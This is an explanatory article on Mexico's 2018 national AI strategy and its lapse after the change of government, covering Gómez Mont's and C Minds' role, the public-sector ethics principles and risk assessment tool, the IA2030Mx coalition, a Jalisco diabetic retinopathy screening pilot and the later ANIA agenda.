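# Constanza Gómez Mont on what became of Mexico's 2018 AI strategy

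## What Mexico's 2018 AI strategy contained and Gómez Mont's part in it

In March 2018 the Office of the President of Mexico launched a national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), which its makers call the first in Latin America. It consisted of five actions, most of them steps towards a fuller policy that had not yet been written. President Enrique Peña Nieto had less than nine months left in office, and the government of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, which took over in December, did not continue the work.

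Constanza Gómez Mont founded and directs C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on policy for new technologies. C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights wrote "Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico", the 2018 policy report on which the government built its strategy. She later sat on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021.

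She has also written about the strategy with Enrique Zapata. They wrote *Mexico* (Gomez-Mont and Zapata, 2020), a policy brief for the development bank CAF, as two of the people who had led the work, she from civil society and he from government. Their article *Mexico* (Zapata and Gomez-Mont), on Apolitical, a website for public servants, went through the five actions and named some of the bodies that were to carry them out.

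The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, gives the main outside account in a review of AI in Latin American governments prepared with CAF (OECD, 2022). It could not obtain the strategy document, titled "IA-MX 2018", and relied on reports from people involved in the work. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

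### From the British-funded study to the launch

According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the work began in 2017, when the Mexican government decided to open a national conversation about AI. It wanted to know which foreign example to follow. In parts of Asia the state controlled how companies designed and used the technology, North American governments mostly left it to business, and Europe was moving towards strong regulation. The first step was a study of how ready Mexico was for AI.

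Accounts differ slightly on who commissioned that study. Zapata and Gomez-Mont name the Mexican and British governments, acting through the Prosperity Fund, a British fund for economic development abroad. Malta Business Weekly credits the British Embassy in Mexico, and the OECD mentions only the Mexican government. Most likely, Britain paid and both governments were clients. Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* describes a public meeting on big data and AI policy that brought together the parties involved: C Minds, Oxford Insights, the British Embassy and the National Digital Strategy Coordination, the federal office for digital policy.

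For the study, C Minds and Oxford Insights gathered the views of more than 80 Mexican experts and turned them into short-, medium- and long-term recommendations in five areas. *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary by DataGovHub at George Washington University, describes these areas in some detail.

On government and public services, the authors proposed an AI steering group and an Office for AI that would help ministries put a national strategy into practice. For research and development, they wanted a national AI research centre, closer work between universities and industry, a survey of where the country needed AI, and a "data sandbox" where researchers and companies could share data. They also called for changes to intellectual property law.

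The recommendations on skills included computational thinking in schools, more master's and doctoral places, and certified training for civil servants. On data, the authors asked the government to keep publishing open data, build datasets that represent Mexico properly, and update privacy law. In the same area, they recommended better broadband and 5G networks. On ethics and regulation, the fifth area, they recommended a Mexican AI ethics council, which would issue guidelines and award quality marks, and a review of competition law to account for the value of data.

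The government launched its strategy in March 2018. Yolanda Martínez Mancilla headed the office that coordinated digital policy, and she was due to speak on a panel about AI and blockchain in government on 19 March, according to the programme of *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018), a workshop run by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The policy report that the strategy builds on came out in June, according to Malta Business Weekly. The government must have had the report's recommendations by March, though, because one of the strategy's five actions was to put them out to consultation.

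People confuse the two documents partly because of the order in which they were published. DataGovHub, for example, presents the policy report's recommendations as "Mexico's national AI strategy". These recommendations were advice from two outside organisations, and the government adopted much less than they proposed. The recommended steering group and survey of needs have clear counterparts in the strategy, but its five actions do not include the Office for AI, the research centre, the ethics council or the changes to intellectual property, competition and privacy law.

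### The five actions

The first action was to set up an AI Subcommission to set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate the work of federal bodies. The Office of the President was to lead it, and industry, civil society, universities and some local governments were to have official seats. The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, an entry in its database of national AI policies, places the Subcommission within the existing interministerial commission for the development of electronic government, known by its Spanish initials as CIDGE. It was therefore an executive body without its own AI statute. It is the only one of the five actions for which the available accounts identify a definite legal form.

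The second action was to find out how AI was being used and where the country needed it. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the telecommunications industry's chamber was to document uses and needs among companies. The action also included identifying good practice within government, but neither they nor the OECD say which office would do this.

A public consultation came next. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that it was to cover the medium- and long-term recommendations of the 2018 policy report, which suggests that the government meant to handle the short-term ones itself. The OECD describes the subject more broadly, as the opportunities and challenges of AI in Mexico. The consultation did take place, but it was held by IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies formed in 2018.

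The fourth action was for the government to promote Mexico as a leader on AI in the OECD, the G20 and the D9, a group of governments with advanced digital services. This needed little beyond diplomats' time and produced visible results early. Mexico initiated a UN working group in which 34 countries took part, and it led a group on emerging technologies in GEALC, the network of digital-government officials in Latin America and the Caribbean.

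In the last action, the government undertook to work with everyone interested towards an official National AI Policy that would carry over from one administration to the next. The 2018 strategy was not yet that policy, and its makers knew that time was short. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term. Mexicans voted on 1 July 2018 (Zapata and Gomez-Mont put the election in the spring), and López Obrador took office on 1 December, about eight months after the strategy's launch and five months after the vote. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that much of the government's digital work halted with the new administration as priorities shifted.

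Neither account gives a budget, deadline or measurable target for any of the five actions. The OECD never saw the original document, which may have contained more than its makers later described. A strategy without funding would not have been unusual. When the OECD compared the strategies of six other countries in the region, it found clear funding mechanisms only in Colombia's, though several others set measurable goals or assigned responsibilities.

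### The General Principles

Alongside the strategy, the government produced two texts on the ethics of AI in the public sector, a set of General Principles and a tool for assessing an AI system's risks. Both applied to the federal public administration, not to private companies. The OECD dates the publication of the principles to November 2018, the last month of Peña Nieto's term, and lists the National Digital Strategy Coordination, the AI Subcommission and the Secretariat of the Civil Service as the responsible bodies.

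There are fourteen principles, and with them Mexico became the first country in the region to publish a framework of this kind. In the OECD's English version, which sorts them under the headings of the OECD's own AI principles, they come to the following:

1. Make social welfare the main goal of using AI, and aim it at public problems.
2. Take an inclusive approach, so that vulnerable groups share in the benefits.
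3. Monitor and evaluate the effects of a system, to make sure that it serves its purpose.
4. Protect people's will and freedoms, including their right to self-determination.
5. Put safety, integrity and human dignity first in design and use, and keep watch on anything that may affect them.
6. Promote equality by reducing discriminatory bias in data and models.
7. Promote justice by giving people a route, with human staff at the other end, to challenge a system's decision and have it corrected.
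8. Build in privacy from the design stage, through consent and personal control over data.
9. Explain to users how the system reaches a decision about them, and what benefits and risks its use may bring.
10. Tell the public as much as confidentiality allows about how developers trained the system and how it arrives at decisions.
11. Publish the results of evaluations, if possible in versions for different audiences.
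12. Reduce risk and uncertainty continuously, and prepare responses to the effects of AI.
13. Protect users' data, above all sensitive attributes, and give notice when something may have gone wrong with them.
14. Settle the responsibilities of everyone involved in designing, developing, introducing and using the technology.

Some of these principles are aspirations that few officials would dispute, but others would have changed daily practice. An agency that followed the seventh and ninth could not turn down a citizen because of a computer's output without explaining the decision and offering a person to appeal to. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the strategy and its accompanying documents made it possible to build "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector. However, the OECD classifies the principles and the tool as self-regulation, alongside codes of conduct and guidelines,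 and records no budget for them. By that classification, they were guidance for agencies to apply to themselves, and a law would still have been needed.

### How the risk assessment tool worked

Officials need more than such general principles to decide what to do with a particular piece of software. The second document, the Impact Analysis Guide, was meant to help them do so. Its designers modelled it on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its accompanying questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. By 2022 only Mexico and Uruguay in the region had issued anything similar, according to the ethics chapter of the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, which explains how the Mexican version worked.

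An agency first answered a questionnaire about its system. The questions covered five dimensions:

- how the system uses and manages data
- the process
- how autonomous the system is, and what it does
- its impact on individuals, companies and society
- its impact on the government's own operations

Each answer earned a score, which a multiplier then adjusted according to how many of six areas the matter touched: physical or mental effects, user experience, standards and regulations, objectives, operations, and reputation. The agency used the resulting scores, one for each dimension and one overall, to determine an impact level from 1 to 4, with heavier duties at higher levels.

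Suppose a ministry wants software to rank applicants for a cash grant, and will pay families from the top of the list until the money runs out. The data would include income and household records, and perhaps health or disability records, all of them sensitive. The process is the selection of beneficiaries, where a mistake means that a family entitled to help gets none. The autonomy score should be modest if staff review each case and treat the ranking as one piece of advice, but if the ministry pays straight from the list, it has in effect let the software decide.

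The fourth dimension would weigh most. Losing the grant could mean hunger or debt for an applicant, and errors in the data could push whole groups down the list. The government's operations would also be affected, because the programme could not pay anyone if the ranking failed. The multiplier would raise these scores, because a wrong ranking affects people's health, their experience as users, the programme's rules and objectives, and the ministry's reputation.

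A system was rated level IV, the highest, if it had high or very high impact in two or more dimensions, including social and economic scope. The grant software would very probably qualify. The ministry would then have to register it with the federal Digital Government Unit before switching it on, with a full description of its function, aims and expected impact. It would also have to give the unit a report on ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses, and set aside resources for research into the system's effects.

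Once the system was in use, the ministry would test its robustness, reliability and integrity every quarter. It would publish the variables and metadata of the training data and the method behind the model, and give users and the public a clear description of the model and its expected impact. A rejected applicant would be entitled to a timely explanation of how and why the decision was made, including the variables and the logic. Every six months the ministry would report publicly on how effective and efficient the system was.

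By contrast, a program that only checks whether an application form is complete, and leaves every decision to staff, should score far lower on autonomy and on its effect on people, so the agency using it would face lighter duties. Grading systems this way saves agencies a lot of paperwork on harmless software.

As the OECD describes it, the scheme had two weak points. The Digital Government Unit would receive the ministry's registration and report, but the listed level IV duties did not require the unit's approval before the system went live. Under the seventh General Principle, people were to have a human-run channel for appeals, but the listed duties did not include setting one up. The rejected applicant would learn why the software had ranked the family low, but would have to rely on the principle or on ordinary administrative law to challenge the result.

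## Why the strategy stopped, in Gómez Mont's account and in the record

Gómez Mont's published explanation of the halt is one sentence long. In their 2020 article, Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that Mexico's administration changed after the elections and much of the government's digital work "took a halt with a shift in policy priorities". They do not name López Obrador, describe the new priorities or say what happened to the officials and bodies that had worked on AI.

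They give more space to what they think readers should remember, which is that Mexico had been the first country in Latin America to develop an AI strategy, that it was one of the few in the world with an official roadmap, and that the IA2030Mx coalition was "stronger than ever". On that basis they offer Mexico as a blueprint for other governments. The roadmap claim was already doubtful in 2020, because the government had stopped following it.

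Both authors were judging work they had led. CAF dates the policy brief, the other version of their account, to 4 June 2020. Zapata worked for the bank by then, and its shareholders are mostly governments. C Minds also works with public bodies. This may explain why they wrote about the halt so mildly.

The article and the brief are the main evidence of what Gómez Mont thinks about the halt, but she wrote both with Zapata, so readers cannot separate her judgement from his. Her colleague Claudia del Pozo joined C Minds in 2016 and directed an area there that became a separate think tank, the Eon Institute, in 2023. Del Pozo runs the institute and is also a senior consultant for C Minds, according to the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo*. In February 2025 she was a guest on a podcast about Mexico. Its programme notes, Mexico Centered's *Mexico's Artificial Intelligence Future Pt. 1* (2025),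 state more bluntly that the country had once been a leader in AI but that progress had stalled. The podcast's makers wrote those notes, so they are not evidence of Gómez Mont's opinion.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont end with five recommendations to other governments:

1. Measure where the government and the country's AI sector stand before making a plan.
2. Form partnerships across sectors, with open channels for people to take part.
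3. Involve other branches and levels of government, to keep up momentum and make the work last.
4. Keep human rights and widely shared benefits at the centre.
5. Find public and private funding, so that the strategy is sturdy enough for the long run.

The third and fifth recommendations deal directly with continuity. The second helps indirectly, since partners outside government stay when officials leave. Mexico had followed the second but not the other two. Some local governments were to have seats on the AI Subcommission, but none of the five actions gave Congress a role, and the known accounts record no budget. The advice therefore explains more about the halt than the sentence about priorities does, although it does not state that Mexico's strategy failed for lack of these things.

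### What happened to the office, the Subcommission and the principles

The National Digital Strategy Coordination (Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional), which had run the AI work, stayed in the Office of the President as a technical support unit. A regulation published on 9 December 2019 delegated to it the power to set federal policy on information technology, as the office explains in a later set of rules. Carlos Emiliano Calderón Mercado came to head the office, and Zapata moved to CAF. The new team had the authority to resume the work on AI but did not do so.

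It is harder to trace what happened to the AI Subcommission, which nobody seems to have formally dissolved. The best evidence is UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an assessment of how ready Mexico was to use AI ethically. More than 250 people and organisations contributed through 18 discussion groups that UNESCO held with ANIA, the alliance convened from the Senate in 2023. UNESCO listed the public bodies that could influence how Mexico governs AI, including the Coordination, the telecoms regulator, the data protection institute and an interministerial commission on information technology and security, but not the Subcommission. UNESCO also found that it was unclear which authorities were responsible for which parts of AI policy, which is the problem the Subcommission was meant to solve.

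The General Principles also seem to have lapsed quietly. UNESCO mentions them in its history of Mexican AI policy, yet concludes that the country had no instrument to guide the ethical adoption of AI. The principles were guidance that agencies applied to themselves, with no penalties, so officials could ignore them without repealing them.

UNESCO's account of 2018 cannot independently confirm the article by Zapata and Gomez-Mont, because a footnote credits its history of that period to that article. UNESCO's findings about later years rest on other evidence.

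Mexico's diplomacy on AI continued, so the halt was mainly in domestic policy. Under López Obrador the country signed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, took part in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments launched in June 2020, and approved UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. None of these commitments legally obliged the government to write a national plan.

### The López Obrador government's own digital policy

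In 2018 the Coordination announced the steps it would take to prepare the new government's digital strategy. The Consejo Consultivo, a council of outside advisers to the federal telecoms regulator (IFT), later found that none of these steps dealt with AI policy. In its *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, written around 2021, the council argued that AI belonged in a national plan because so many authorities at different levels of government would have to act together. It conceded that some people might think nobody had yet made the case for this. Universities and companies were promoting their own projects, but the council judged these insufficient without continuous and coordinated government action.

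The finished digital strategy, binding on the whole federal administration, appeared in the official gazette on 6 September 2021. This was almost three years into López Obrador's term and more than a year after Zapata and Gomez-Mont had written about changed priorities. The Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional's *Acuerdo por el que se expide la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2021-2024* (2021) rests on five principles: austerity, fighting corruption, efficient digital processes, information security and technological sovereignty. Its two parts, one on technology inside the federal administration and one on internet access for the population, contain nine specific objectives. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the text. The closest passage is a line supporting transparent code and algorithms and the protection of people from arbitrary uses of technology.

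One reason Calderón's office gave was waste. It wrote that earlier governments had used the fashion for digitalisation as a pretext for squandering public money out of sight, and had bought equipment indiscriminately on the argument that what they had would become obsolete. The remedy was to standardise purchases, publish contracts, share systems between agencies and prefer free software, which anyone may run, study and change.

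Another reason was inequality. A large part of the population still had no internet access, mostly on the edges of cities and in remote, poor villages where private companies saw no profit. The government wanted to connect public squares, clinics, schools and community spaces, partly through a subsidiary of the state electricity company. It quoted López Obrador's slogan that, for the good of all, the poor come first. Even in 2022, only 78 per cent of Mexicans aged six or over used the internet, according to survey figures that UNESCO cites.

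The office also wanted independence from suppliers and other countries. It defined technological sovereignty as the nation's exclusive right to decide its digital policy without outside interference. The 2021 text does not mention the 2018 AI strategy or the study behind it, but a plan that began with British funding and a British consultancy would have been awkward to defend by that standard.

These aims did not rule out work on AI. A consultation and a committee cost little compared with a fibre-optic network, and the 2018 risk assessment tool would have suited a government worried about arbitrary technology. One of the nine objectives was to improve social programmes through technology, and its listed measures included tracking how those programmes allocate public money. If an agency had used AI for that, it could have used the tool to work out which checks to make.

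UNESCO judged the 2021 strategy to be only a set of guidelines on austerity and on making good use of the administration's computers, not really a plan for digital transformation. UNESCO also cited a consultancy's estimate that federal spending on information technology equipment fell from 0.69 per cent of programmable expenditure in 2018 to 0.56 per cent in 2023. In *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes*, the economists Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026) credit the strategy with laying a basis in infrastructure and data, but agree that it was not a plan for AI.

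Velasco Torres and Martínez Armenta (2026), in *Retos de la aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial en la política pública*, offer a milder reading of the whole period. They write that after the change of government in 2018, the use of AI fitted in with administrative reforms meant to restore citizens' trust, because it could strengthen transparency and accountability. AI may have had that potential, but their reading is hard to reconcile with a government strategy that leaves AI out, and they also report that public data remained scattered, out of date and badly standardised.

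### What the fall in the readiness index can show

Commentators often illustrate the harm done by the halt with the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by Oxford Insights, the consultancy that co-wrote the 2018 policy report. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that Mexico had dropped from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th. Ponce (2025), vice-president of the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence, put the drop at 46 places in the presentation *Estado actual de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*.

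Mexico's ranks of 22nd and 68th are both genuine, but they are not directly comparable. As UNESCO explains, the 22nd place comes from the 2017 edition, which covered only the OECD's 35 members, while the 68th comes from the 2023 edition, which covered 193 countries. Mexico was below the middle of the smaller group and in the top 36 per cent of the larger one, so its relative position improved. Oxford Insights also revised its scoring as it widened the index. The first edition came out before the strategy, so the 22nd place cannot have been a result of it.

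UNESCO's better comparison follows the same countries over time. In 2017 Mexico ranked ahead of 13 OECD members, among them Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Chile. By 2023 all 13 had overtaken it, and the best of them led by about 20 points. If the 21 countries that were already ahead stayed there, Mexico had gone from 22nd to last in the original group. It also trailed its larger neighbours in the region in 2023:

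| Country | Overall score, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 63.7 |
| Chile | 61.95 |
| Colombia | 57.85 |
| Argentina | 57.72 |
| Mexico | 50.37 |

Mexico did lose ground, though the number 46 does not measure how much, and it is unclear how far the abandoned strategy was to blame. In 2023 Mexico scored 68.49 for data and infrastructure, 43.08 for government and 39.55 for technology. The government score depends partly on whether a country has a strategic vision for AI, so a country without a strategy automatically loses points. The 2023 Latin American AI Index has the same circularity. It gave Mexico 8.33 points out of 100 for strategy, against a regional average of 35.41, mainly because Mexico had no AI strategy in force. The government and strategy scores reflect the lack of a strategy, but they do not measure whether that lack harmed companies, researchers or citizens. The low technology score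 probably has causes that the strategy's five administrative actions would not have removed.

UNESCO found that in 2024 Mexico had no national plan or strategy for AI, and that the early momentum towards one had stopped. Researchers have since treated this as common knowledge. Sued's 2025 article on how Mexican scientists see the technology, *Inteligencia artificial y futuros deseables*, starts from the lack of public policy, regulation and a national strategy. Ponce made the same point that June, and recommended a long-term strategy with an authority to direct it.

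### Why the planned safeguard did not hold

The fifth action of the 2018 strategy, to "promote continuity through changing administrations", was only a promise to write a lasting policy later. If that policy was unfinished when Peña Nieto left office, the next president would have to approve it, so this action depended on the continuity it was supposed to provide. Zapata and Gomez-Mont do not say whether anyone presented the plan to López Obrador's team between the election and the inauguration.

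One explanation for the failure is that no law or budget backed the strategy. The new government could drop it without asking Congress, amending a law or even making an announcement. Few people had reason to protest, because the halt took no grant, job or legal right from any large group. Years later UNESCO still found no line for AI in the federal budget. A law would have made it harder to let the work lapse unnoticed, but might not have saved the strategy, because López Obrador's coalition won majorities in both chambers in 2018 and the lower house approves the federal budget every year.

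The strategy also depended on a single office, the Office of the President, which was to lead the Subcommission and whose digital team shared responsibility for the General Principles. Replacing a small group of people was therefore enough to stop most of the work. The IFT's advisers saw the same weakness and urged the regulator to take the lead on AI because, as an autonomous body, it could give national projects continuity. But autonomy also offered limited protection, as a constitutional reform in December 2024 provided for the IFT's abolition.

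Martínez-Del Campo and his co-authors describe a wider pattern they call *intermitencia sexenal*, the interruption of federal policy with each six-year presidential term. They consider it a substantial obstacle to AI in Mexico and contrast the country with Brazil and Chile, which keep their national strategies up to date. They do not examine how the 2018 strategy ended, but the Chilean case suggests that a change of president need not end such a policy. Chile also bars its presidents from serving consecutive terms. Sebastián Piñera's government published a national AI policy in October 2021, and Gabriel Boric's government, from the opposing political camp, updated it in January 2025. The policy belonged to the science ministry, and the update was a decree in the official gazette. Chile's example makes the six-year term a poor explanation on its own, though one case cannot prove that a ministry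 protects a policy better than a president's office does.

The remaining explanation, a deliberate change of priorities, has the strongest documentary support. The new government kept the responsible office, gave it authority over federal digital policy and issued a binding strategy about austerity, connectivity and sovereignty. It had the means to continue the work on AI and chose to work on other things. The documents do not show a decision to reject the 2018 strategy. Officials may have weighed it and found it too costly, too foreign or too closely tied to Peña Nieto, or they may hardly have considered it.

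Zapata and Gomez-Mont were therefore right about the immediate cause. Because the strategy had no law or money behind it and relied on one office, the new government's loss of interest in AI was enough to end the federal work, though these weaknesses did not cause that loss of interest. Zapata and Gomez-Mont had helped to make the plan, and their article addresses its weaknesses only as advice to others.

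## The coalition that carried the work on outside the federal government

IA2030Mx began while Peña Nieto was still president, so it was not founded to fill a gap the government had left. Accounts differ on who took the lead. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched the coalition together with companies, civil society and universities. The OECD's policy database entry, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, credits nine institutions from all sectors and calls the result a citizen coalition. Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, lists C Minds among the founders. Federal officials probably helped start the coalition but did not control it, which would explain why it survived their departure.

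Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the coalition began with 10 institutions and had more than 110 by 2020. The computer engineer Dora-Luz Flores writes in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* that startups and media joined too. The members wanted to coordinate their efforts, present a common position to government and apply the OECD's AI principles to Mexican conditions. A public agency could join without committing to the coalition's later proposals.

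### How the coalition wrote the 2020 agenda

The coalition started with a national survey. Cristina Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that more than 1,500 people, from every state, answered it. At the time, she directed the AI for Good Lab at C Minds, which co-led the coalition.

At the end of 2019, a year into López Obrador's term, the coalition set up six working groups to draft recommendations for a national strategy. Five took up the areas of the 2018 policy report: ethics, public administration, research, skills and data, with the data group also covering cybersecurity. The sixth, on Mexicans living abroad, was new. C Minds, which had helped write the 2018 report, chaired the process. This saved the coalition from starting again, but it also put a strong advocate of the earlier framework in charge. It is unclear how many people sat in the groups or how they settled disagreements.

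The coalition published the agenda in 2020. Its general aims were to make companies more competitive, reduce inequality and limit the social and environmental risks of AI. Two of its more concrete proposals appear in the 2021 recommendations of the Consejo Consultivo del IFT, the telecoms regulator's outside advisers. One was that a national AI strategy should help the regulator and the federal government extend telecoms networks. The other was a national cybersecurity strategy, to be drawn up within CIDGE, the interministerial commission that had also housed the AI Subcommission. CIDGE had set up a cybersecurity subcommission under the civilian intelligence agency in 2017, so the coalition was proposing to use existing bodies.

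No federal ministry is known to have adopted any of the agenda's proposals as policy. The Consejo came closest by using the agenda's themes in its advice to the regulator, the IFT. For example, it urged the IFT to make the case for public investment in AI and to look for telecoms projects that public money could make viable. But the Consejo could only advise, and it listed the agenda among Mexican initiatives that had not been continued.

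The OECD's database lists the agenda as an active national AI strategy, with the Ministry of Economy and IA2030Mx responsible for it. The listed objectives repeat the five actions of the government's 2018 strategy almost word for word. In 2024, neither UNESCO nor the Latin American AI index, ILIA's *Ficha Mexico* (2024), found an official strategy, but anyone relying on the OECD's database could conclude that Mexico had one throughout these years.

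The same entry puts spending at about €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat but not for research centres or training programmes. The coalition's board reports on progress, and the OECD records an evaluation whose results are not public. Flores credits the coalition with advancing research, international cooperation and training, but gives no figures. She also says the universities involved have a persistent problem securing lasting funding.

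### The eye-screening project in Jalisco

C Minds also continued its work through state governments and development banks. In 2019 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) launched fAIr LAC, a programme for the responsible use of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its Mexican hub, in Guadalajara, was a joint venture of the bank, the Jalisco state government, the university Tecnológico de Monterrey and C Minds. The hub supported more than 21 startups and tested AI on social problems.

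Its best-documented test, RETINA-IA, dealt with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but only 6 per cent of Mexican diabetics are referred to an ophthalmologist. The main account is an IDB case study by Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro (2023), *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética*. The bank was reporting on its own project, though the study openly describes what went wrong.

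From August 2021 to March 2022, staff at three public clinics in Guadalajara photographed patients' retinas. The photographs went to both the state's college of ophthalmologists and a program that looked for signs of disease. The doctors made the diagnosis, and the clinics referred patients who needed it to a public hospital. Although the state government had its own AI models, the project used EyeArt for this, a commercial product with US regulatory approval, at about nine dollars a diagnosis. The partners mainly built the service around the software by training staff, setting up a telemedicine platform and creating a quick route to hospital.

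They screened 1,053 people, with these results:

| Finding | Patients |
|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | 633 |
| Mild or moderate retinopathy | 114 |
| Severe or proliferative (most advanced) retinopathy | 54 |
| Eye surgically removed | 65 |
| Photograph impossible to grade | 187 |

Tejerina and colleagues write that about 29 per cent of patients arrived without knowing they had a retinal condition. That share corresponds to the 306 people in the last three rows of the table, of whom only 54 were diagnosed with severe or proliferative disease. The rest had lost an eye or had photographs that nobody could grade. The project did find people at risk of going blind, but they made up far less than 29 per cent of patients.

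The software correctly flagged 286 of the same 306 people for referral, or 93 per cent. That rate is a weak measure of how well it detected severe disease, because most of the group did not have that diagnosis. It also flagged 190 of the 747 people who did not need a referral. That may be acceptable for a first filter before a doctor's review, but the software would have been a poor substitute for the doctor, since it assigned the correct grade to only 36 per cent of severe cases and 46 per cent of proliferative ones.

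The clearest gain was a shorter wait for a diagnosis, which fell from an average of 14 days to one or two as the team gained experience. But only 129 of the 241 people referred to the hospital kept their appointments, which limits how much faster diagnosis can help. Some of the others had moved or died, and some were not interested.

A cost-benefit study for the project projected a return of 9.5 pesos for each peso spent if Jalisco extended the screening to seven clinics. It estimated benefits of 324.6 million pesos over ten years, nearly all from higher productivity, and costs of 34.2 million. The projection assumed that each clinic would screen eight patients a day and that the screening would reach 91 per cent of the target population. The pilot had averaged five to seven patients a day, and its patient lists were so out of date that doctors had to recruit through WhatsApp groups.

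After the state health ministry's ethics committee approved the project, the partners noticed that they had not fully settled who was legally responsible, who would keep the data and how far patients' consent extended. They formed a committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance, and rewrote the consent form to cover future use of the data. The federal risk assessment tool of 2018 was designed to identify such questions before a system went live.

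Tejerina and colleagues found that decisions were slow because nobody was clearly in charge of operations, and they advised future projects to pay everyone a fixed salary instead of relying on interns and volunteers. They do not distinguish C Minds' work from its partners'. Tec de Monterrey reported that the specialists hoped to hand the project over to the state health ministry within about nine months, but it is unclear whether the ministry took it on.

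### ANIA and its agenda for 2024 to 2030

In 2023 Senator Alejandra Lagunes brought the national discussion back to a federal institution, this time the Senate. She coordinated ANIA, an alliance of people from government, universities, companies and civil society. The alliance organised working groups and public meetings, and worked with UNESCO on the 2024 assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI. The British Embassy had helped to bring about the 2018 study, and according to the OECD's *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, it also worked with ANIA on an updated overview of AI in Mexico.

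ANIA published its proposed national agenda in 2024, in time for the government that took office that October. In *ANIA Mexico Use Case*, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2024) explain that the agenda made eight policy recommendations, divided into 56 actions. They also report that ANIA's training programme reached more than 3,000 people and that it documented 14 AI projects.

Robles Belmont and Sued, researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, describe the contents in more detail in *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). ANIA asked the new government to include AI in its national development plan and digital strategy, teach it at every level of education, and retrain workers throughout their careers. It also called for more research funding, centres of excellence, open-source software and a survey of who was doing what in Mexican AI. To encourage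 innovation in cybersecurity, it proposed sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision and lighter rules.

Skills, research, infrastructure, cybersecurity and governance had already been themes of the 2020 agenda, and the 2018 strategy had promised to find out how Mexicans were using AI. The OECD names ANIA as the main body responsible for carrying out the 2020 agenda. The sandboxes, the attention to the environmental effects of data centres and the indicators for measuring progress appear to be new. The timing was also new, since the 2018 strategy had appeared in the last months of a presidency, whereas ANIA wrote for a president with six years ahead.

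No known account lists Gómez Mont or C Minds among ANIA's participants. The clearest link is Martínez Pinto, the former C Minds lab director, who co-wrote the report on ANIA for the development bank CAF. C Minds may have contributed to a working group without any public record of it, but nothing suggests that it led ANIA as it led the drafting of the 2020 agenda.

### The case for coalitions, and against

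Coalitions can preserve knowledge and contacts while a government is not interested. Martínez Pinto saw this need early, telling Malta Business Weekly that changes of administration were the main threat to a Mexican strategy and that it needed champions among both public servants and legislators. The later record partly supports this approach. The groups that C Minds chaired kept working through López Obrador's first years, the regulator's advisers drew on their writing, and ANIA took up many of the same themes when a senator was ready to lead. Without the coalition, ANIA might have had to start from the 2018 documents alone. The coalition's members also kept gaining practical experience in projects such as the one in Jalisco, where they could learn from mistakes on a small scale, in three clinics.

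But neither IA2030Mx nor ANIA could require an agency to do anything. A coalition can prepare a policy, but it can do little except try to persuade a government that does not want one. By 2024 they had produced two national agendas between them, and Mexico still had no national strategy.

Funding was also uneven. The coalition's reported budget was tiny, and the IDB's support for Jalisco went to one state and to problems that suited a pilot. Such partners can also influence what a coalition works on. CAF worked with Microsoft, which has a direct interest in how Mexico regulates AI, to produce a favourable report that presents ANIA as a model for other countries. This partnership does not make the report's figures wrong, but it is a reason to seek a more independent assessment.

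Robles Belmont and Sued compared ANIA's agenda with two OECD papers, one on national computing capacity and one on the future risks of AI. The OECD wanted governments to invest in computing power and restrict dangerous uses. ANIA gave the state a smaller role, mostly attracting private investment, and relied more on public awareness than on regulation to prevent harm. They conclude that such a policy would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for Mexico to build its own scientific capacity. That seems too harsh, since by their own summary ANIA also asked for research money, centres of excellence and technological sovereignty. Their criticism on regulation is better supported, but they do not show that companies pressed for the softer line. It may simply be what such a mixed group could agree on.

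Speaking with one voice also has a drawback, because people outside the coalition may want something else. In August 2024, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues published separate recommendations that gave human rights a central place. Some contributors were experts the Mexican government had nominated to the Global Partnership on AI. Robles Belmont and Sued describe groups like ANIA as a "vanguard", a fairly small circle whose vision of a technology is not yet accepted by the wider society. Unlike a parliament, a coalition can publish its vision without putting it to a vote.

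### Gómez Mont at UNESCO and on the environment

Gómez Mont's work on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics followed a similar method, except that states had to take a position on the result, a step the Mexican coalition lacked. In 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 experts, including her, to write a draft. According to the Consejo Consultivo del IFT, UNESCO consulted experts from 155 countries as well as civil society and companies such as Google and Microsoft. It then sent the text to its 193 member states for comment, and government experts negotiated the final version. The recommendation is not binding either, but even López Obrador's government, which had let the 2018 strategy lapse, approved it.

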